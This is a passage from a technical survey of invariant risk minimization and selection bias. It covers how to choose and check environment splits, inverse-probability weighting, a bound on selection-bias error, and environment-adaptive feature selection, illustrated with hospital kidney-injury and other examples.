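Exact IRM can also fail. When two predictors are both invariant, it picks the one with the lower training error, which may have a higher error in other environments. Kamath and colleagues give an example with errors of 0.47 and $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$, where $\theta$ differs between environments. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the second predictor, which has the higher error wherever $\theta$ is positive.

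The constraint is also sensitive to small changes in the environments. With three environments where $\alpha$ was exactly 0.25, the linear form of IRM found the stable predictor. When Kamath and colleagues changed the values to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and $\beta$ by similar amounts, the linear form could only predict zero. They made these changes to imitate sampling noise, but a slightly invalid split would produce the same kind of differences. IRMv1 is less affected by such differences if the penalty is not too heavy.

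Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their theorem to nonlinear models but couldn't find a suitable condition for when environments are diverse enough. Kamath and colleagues found one for features and labels with finitely many values. If the probabilities in the environments are analytic functions of some parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness, exact IRM can use almost any two environments to find everything that is invariant across the whole family of environments. Continuity alone is not enough, because the probabilities can then change in a new way outside the range of the training environments. This more favourable result does not contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, whose features are continuous and can be combined in infinitely many ways.

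### Changing only the grouping

The cleanest way to study a split is to keep the data the same and change only the grouping. Lin and colleagues came close with Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, where the pooled data match and only the environments determine which feature IRM learns. In their land-cover task, they also changed the attribute on the same data, but used a method that learns its own split.

*Balancing Fairness and Robustness via Partial Invariance* (2021) sorts the same 24 simulated environments into between 1 and 24 groups of equal size, then trains IRMv1 separately within each group. Using one group is ordinary IRM, while using 24 gives each environment its own ERM classifier. The single-group solution favored fairness over low error, and intermediate numbers of groups gave a compromise. When the environments were far apart and overlapped little, grouping seemed to improve both fairness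 and error.

*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) explains how grouping can help. Suppose the relationship between a blood test and a disease depends only on which of two types of machine a hospital uses. The test looks unstable across all the hospitals, so IRM discards it. If we group the hospitals by machine and apply IRM within each group, the test is stable and both models can use it. To choose between the models in a new hospital, we need to know which machine it has.

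## Choosing, checking and correcting a split

Grouping hospitals by machine works because somebody knows that the machine affects the blood test and nothing else that matters. Judging any other attribute takes similar knowledge of how the data arose. Four questions cover most of what one needs to know about a candidate attribute U:

1. When did U take its value? If this happened before the label took its own, the label cannot have affected U. If it happened afterwards, the label or one of its effects may have.
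2. What decided the value of U? A calendar or a lottery is ideal. If the features alone decided it, IRM learns nothing from the split.
3. Does anything unrecorded affect both U and the label, or does U affect the label by a route that the features don't capture? Either makes the split invalid. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes hidden common causes as perhaps the most prominent way for invariance to fail.
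4. Does U change how the suspected spurious features arise? If it doesn't, the split is unlikely to expose them.

The same four questions are also worth asking about the rule that decided who entered the dataset, because that earlier selection can make an attribute unsafe to split by even if the attribute seems to pass all four.

### Four ways to split one hospital dataset

Suppose a region's hospitals pool ten years of admissions to predict which patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during their stay. The features include causes such as age, diabetes and low blood pressure on arrival. The suspected spurious feature is the number of kidney blood tests in the first three days. Doctors order more of these tests when the kidneys begin to fail, so the count is partly an effect of the injury being predicted, and it also depends on local testing habits.

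| Attribute | Precedes the injury? | What decides it | Changes how doctors order tests? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of admission | Yes | The calendar | Only if policy changed | Valid, perhaps uninformative |
| Admitting hospital | Yes | Address, ambulance crew, severity | Usually | Doubtful |
| Referral to a kidney specialist | Usually not | Signs of injury | Yes | Invalid |
| Treatment with dialysis | No | The injury | Yes | Invalid |

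Whether an attribute is a good choice for the split depends on local facts. The year is a poor choice if the hospitals changed their definition of kidney injury partway through, because the date then affects the label directly. It is also a poor choice if they introduced automatic reminders to repeat the blood test and the label comes from that test. The reminders make the split informative by changing how the number of tests relates to injury, but they also make it invalid by changing how many injuries are recorded. Suppose 10% of patients with certain features develop an injury, and doctors detected 60% of these cases before the reminders and 90% afterwards. The recorded risk rises from 6% to 9%, even though the true risk stays at 10%. A label from a source that stayed the same, such as a test that every patient has on discharge, would avoid this.

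Whether a split by admitting hospital is valid depends mainly on how patients get there. If ambulances take the sickest patients to the largest hospital, severity affects both the attribute and the label, and the split is valid only if the features record severity well. If everyone goes to the nearest hospital, that problem mostly disappears, although neighbourhoods may still differ in unrecorded ways.

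Doctors usually refer a patient to a kidney specialist because the kidneys are failing. If a hospital instead refers every diabetic over 70 on arrival, referral depends only on two recorded causes, age and diabetes, so splitting patients by referral is valid but uninformative.

Dialysis follows the injury, but other treatments come before it. For example, a doctor may prescribe an antibiotic on arrival that can damage the kidneys. If the features leave out the antibiotic, splitting on it is invalid, because patients who took it have a higher risk than others with the same features. If the features include it, the split is valid as long as no unrecorded factor, such as the severity of an infection, affected both the prescription and the kidneys. But because the antibiotic is then an input, exact IRM returns the same solution as ERM, though ICP could still use the split.

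The answers also depend on the label. If the hospitals wanted to predict death within a year, referral and dialysis would normally come before the label, so timing would no longer rule them out. But the severity of the kidney injury would still affect both the treatment and the risk of death.

### What an invariance test can show

One way to check a split is to run ICP's test on every set of features. If no set passes, there are at least three possible explanations. The split may use the label or one of its effects, a cause may be missing from the features, or the relationship may really differ between environments.

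The pattern of failure sometimes helps to identify the reason for it. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* suggests testing the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals separately. In the original Example 1, ICP rejects every set because the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment, but a test of the coefficients alone would keep $X_1$. Other patterns are ambiguous. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the average of an unrecorded cause differs between environments, so the line that predicts Y from the recorded cause has the same slope everywhere but a different intercept. Splitting Example 1 by the sign of $X_2$ produces the same pattern for $X_1$, so equal slopes with different intercepts can mean either a missing cause or a bad split.

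Software output may not show that every set failed. The original ICP then returns no features, but the version in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction* (2024) returns all of them, because it excludes a feature only if an accepted set omits it. After a split on the sign of Y, this version would return both $X_1$ and $X_2$ as causes. It is therefore better to check the results for the individual sets as well as the final answer.

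A passed test is no proof of validity either. When we split Example 1 by the sign of $X_2$, the sets containing $X_2$ pass although $X_2$ is an effect of the label. No better test could detect the mistake, because another model produces exactly the same data:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0, 1), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0, 2), \qquad Y \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + \text{Gaussian}(0, \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

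This model has the same joint distribution as Example 1 with all noise variances equal to 1. But here $X_2$ causes Y, the split on its sign is valid, and ICP correctly returns $X_2$. Only outside knowledge, such as whether $X_2$ precedes Y, can distinguish the two models.

Even with good environments, several sets can pass. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that under two conditions on the environments, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of Y and none of its descendants, so the direct causes are the smallest invariant set. The proof assumes a perfect test. In Patel's experiments, two natural test designs were severely miscalibrated, and even the best design rejected true hypotheses more often than it should. A rejection can therefore be a false alarm, and in small environments a pass may only mean that the test had too little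 data to find a difference.

### Weighting back what selection removed

If we know how selection worked, we can sometimes reverse it. Inverse-probability weighting counts each remaining example $1/\pi$ times, where $\pi(x, y)$ is the probability of keeping an example with those features and that label. For any function $g$ of the features and label,

$$E[g(X,Y)] = P(S=1)\; E\!\left[\frac{g(X,Y)}{\pi(X,Y)} \,\Big|\, S=1\right],$$

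provided that $\pi$ is never zero for examples that occur in the full data.

Suppose there are 100 cases, with 25 in each combination of Y and Z. Someone keeps only 5 of the 25 cases in which both are 0, but keeps all 75 of the others.

| Data | Y=1, Z=1 | Y=0, Z=1 | Y=1, Z=0 | Y=0, Z=0 | $P(Y{=}1 \mid Z{=}0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| After selection | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 0.833 |
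| After weighting | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 × 5 | 0.5 |
| Last cell never sampled | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 |

In the full data, Z and Y are independent. After selection, 25 of the 30 cases with Z = 0 have Y = 1. Selection kept a fifth of the cases with Z = 0 and Y = 0, so giving each of the five that remain a weight of 5 restores the original probability that Y = 1 when Z = 0.

Weighting cannot correct the last row, because the data contain no cases from the missing cell to weight. The remaining data would be the same whether that cell had contained 0, 25 or 1,000 cases, but the true value of $P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)$ would be 1, 0.5 or 0.024 respectively.

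Even when every cell has some cases, weighting makes estimates less precise. The usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the result is 10,000/200 = 50, so the 80 remaining cases give about as much precision as 50 equally weighted ones. If each case in the last cell had an independent 20% chance of staying, 3 or 7 might remain instead of 5, and the weighted estimate would then be 0.625 or 0.417.

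We also can't calculate the weight from the 80 remaining cases alone, because they contain no sign that 20 others are missing. We need a record of the dropped cases or information about the full population. Joint balancing needs neither, but it makes Y and Z independent even if they were dependent in the population.

With a split, we can estimate the probabilities from the pooled data, because every example is still there. But weighting each example by $1/P(U=u \mid x, y)$, with all the features in $x$, gives every environment the distribution of the pooled data. The environments then become as useless as random halves. To repair the stable relationship and keep other differences, we would weight by

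$$\frac{P(U=u \mid x_{S^*})}{P(U=u \mid y, x_{S^*})},$$

where $x_{S^*}$ contains only the direct causes. This requires knowing the causes that the split was supposed to reveal. Chen and colleagues' weights avoid this requirement, but only under their independence assumption.

### When outside data are enough

*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) studies when selection can be corrected for without knowing the selection probabilities. It adds the selection variable S to the causal graph and calls $P(y \mid x)$ recoverable if any two models with this graph that produce the same selected data must also have the same $P(y \mid x)$. When there is no outside data, the condition for recoverability is the d-separation condition given earlier (Theorem 1).

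The proof that recovery is impossible when the label affects selection uses two different models that produce the same data. In the earlier hospital example, selective record-keeping raised the recorded share of sick patients from 50% to 75%. A hospital that recorded everybody, in a place where 75% of such patients really are sick, would have the same records. No amount of data from either hospital would reveal which one it came from.

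Theorem 2 shows how data about the whole population can help. Suppose there are some further variables C that the selected data contain together with X and Y, and that somebody has measured together with X in the population. If Y and S are independent given X and C, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c, S=1)\,P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose half of the people with features $x$ live near a clinic and have a 20% risk of a disease, and the other half live far away and have a 40% risk. The clinic sees 80% of those nearby and 20% of the others, whatever their health. The risk in its records is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40%, or 24%. Weighting the two groups by their equal shares in a census gives the correct risk of 30%.

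C and X together must separate Y from S, but C doesn't need to contain every cause of selection. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph in which this works even though one cause of selection is unmeasured. They also show that knowing how common the label is in the population can be enough. If selection depends only on the label, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same in the selected data as in the population, and Bayes' rule then gives the population's $P(y \mid x)$. But all these results require positive probabilities in the selected data, so they don't help with a cell that was empty from the start.

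### Bounding the error when some causes of selection are missing

Population data rarely cover everything that affects selection. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derive a limit on how badly a model could then perform in the full population. Let A be the causes of selection that somebody has measured in the population, and let B be the others, which appear individually only in the selected data. The bound rests on three assumptions:

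- Given A and B, selection is independent of the features and the label.
- Every combination of values that can occur in the population can also occur in the selected data.
- The loss $\ell$ is never negative.

The average loss of a model $f$ in the population is then at most

$$E\!\left[\frac{p(A)}{p(A \mid S=1)} \cdot \frac{\max_b\, p(X,Y \mid A, b, S=1)}{p(X,Y \mid A, S=1)} \cdot \ell(f(X),Y) \,\Big|\, S=1\right].$$

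The first fraction is an ordinary weight that corrects the distribution of A. To correct the rest exactly, the numerator of the second fraction would have to be $p(X,Y \mid A)$ in the population. This is an average of $p(X,Y \mid A, b)$ over the values of B, whose frequencies in the population are unknown. But the average cannot exceed the largest $p(X,Y \mid A, b)$, and by the first assumption each of these probabilities is the same in the selected data as in the population.

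Suppose there is no A, and the risk of a disease is 10% when B is 0 and 40% when B is 1. If B is 1 for 20% of the selected patients, a model that always predicts "no disease" is wrong for 16% of them. The bound is 40%, which would be the true error if B were 1 for everyone in the population. For a model that makes errors on both labels, the largest terms may come from different values of B, so the bound can be higher than the error in any possible population.

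Liu and colleagues also propose a way to guess which variables belong to B. They look for selection probabilities such that weighting each selected example by the inverse of its probability makes the selected data match the population's means and variances. They then choose the variables on which these probabilities clearly depend. The method needs the population mean and variance of every candidate variable, but no individual features or labels from the population.

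They simulated selection from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a health research programme in the United States. The bound was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the best ordinary weighting method. On synthetic data, the bound met this standard in 90% of cases, and the other methods in at most 50%. This comparison favours the bound, because the other methods are designed to estimate the loss itself, and a good estimate is too low about half the time. Their estimates were also closer to the true loss on average. In All of Us, they were about 0.01 too low in log loss, while the bound was 0.06 too high.

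To test the bound on real selection, Liu and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-IV, which contains emergency patients from a single hospital, and used All of Us as the population. The bound was close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. For deaths in hospital, the true loss is unknown. All of Us is also a selected sample because people volunteer for it, so the true loss in the general population might be different.

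The bound can be too low if the second assumption fails, which is more likely with strong selection or few patients. Liu and colleagues suggest three checks. The first compares the estimated selection probabilities in the selected data and in the population. The second measures how uneven the weights are by dividing the number of cases by their effective number. This ratio is 1.6 in the example with 80 cases, and they suggest that a cautious user should want it well below 10. It averaged at least 50 in synthetic populations of 1,000 people and less than 4 in populations of 100,000. The third check, for the first assumption, tests whether the features and label have the same distribution at different selection probabilities once A and the estimated B are held constant. Neither weighting nor these checks can show what happens in a group that is absent from the selected data.

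### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

Correcting a split makes sense if the stable relationship is what one wants to use. Zuo and Wang argue that it often isn't the best basis for prediction when some causes of the label are unrecorded. A feature that is not a cause can then carry information about the missing ones. Their example is

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X,$$

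where $C_1$, $C_2$ and both noise terms are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody has recorded $C_1$. X does not affect Y, but $X + C_2$ is a noisy measurement of $C_1$. On data from this model, the best rule using only the recorded cause predicts $C_2$, and the best rule using both features predicts $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$. The table gives the mean squared error of these two rules after various changes.

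| Change in the new environment | $C_2$ only | $C_2$ and X |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of $C_1$ rises by 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in X | 2 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise of variance 4 in $C_1$ | 6 | 2.5 |

If the hidden cause changes, the rule that uses only the recorded cause does much worse, because its input doesn't reflect the change. Using X is harmful only when X itself becomes much noisier. If the training environments differ in the mean of $C_1$, no set of features is invariant, so a method that requires an invariant set would have none to use.

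Zuo and Wang therefore propose choosing the features separately for each new environment. Their method, EACS, works as follows:

1. Train one predictor for each candidate set of features on the pooled training data.
2. In each training environment, measure the error of every predictor and summarise the distribution of the features, for instance by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose the predictor with the lowest error, or to average several predictors.
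4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and apply the rule.

The training environments must include some in which X becomes unreliable, or the method can't learn when to drop it. Even with more environments, no rule based on unlabelled features can choose correctly in both of the last two rows of the table. The features have exactly the same distribution in both, with a variance of 7 for X, but dropping X is right in one and a serious mistake in the other. Choosing between them requires knowing which of the two changes is plausible.

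The main alternative to EACS in the experiments was a contextual predictor, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary. In simulations of the example above, the contextual predictor had a lower error than EACS (1.81 versus 2.11). EACS did better when there were at least five irrelevant features, or when the changes in training were much weaker than those in testing.

The first real dataset contains hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Each of the 730 days was an environment, and the only features were four weather measurements. EACS had a mean squared error of 33.78, compared with 35.08 for least squares on all four features and 30.37 for the contextual predictor. ICP selected no features and so always predicted the average, with an error of 47.44. EACS's error was about 4% lower than that of least squares, which is a modest improvement for a method that receives the day's weather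 data before predicting.

On census data, with each state as an environment and income as the label, the differences were even smaller. The error was 0.6140 for EACS, 0.6134 for the contextual predictor and 0.6165 for least squares. Zuo and Wang note that results varied much more between groups of states than between these methods. However, replacing the learned summary with simple fixed statistics raised the contextual predictor's error to 1.18, while EACS's error rose only to 0.6152. Most of the contextual predictor's increase came from Alaska, whose summary was far outside the range of the training states.
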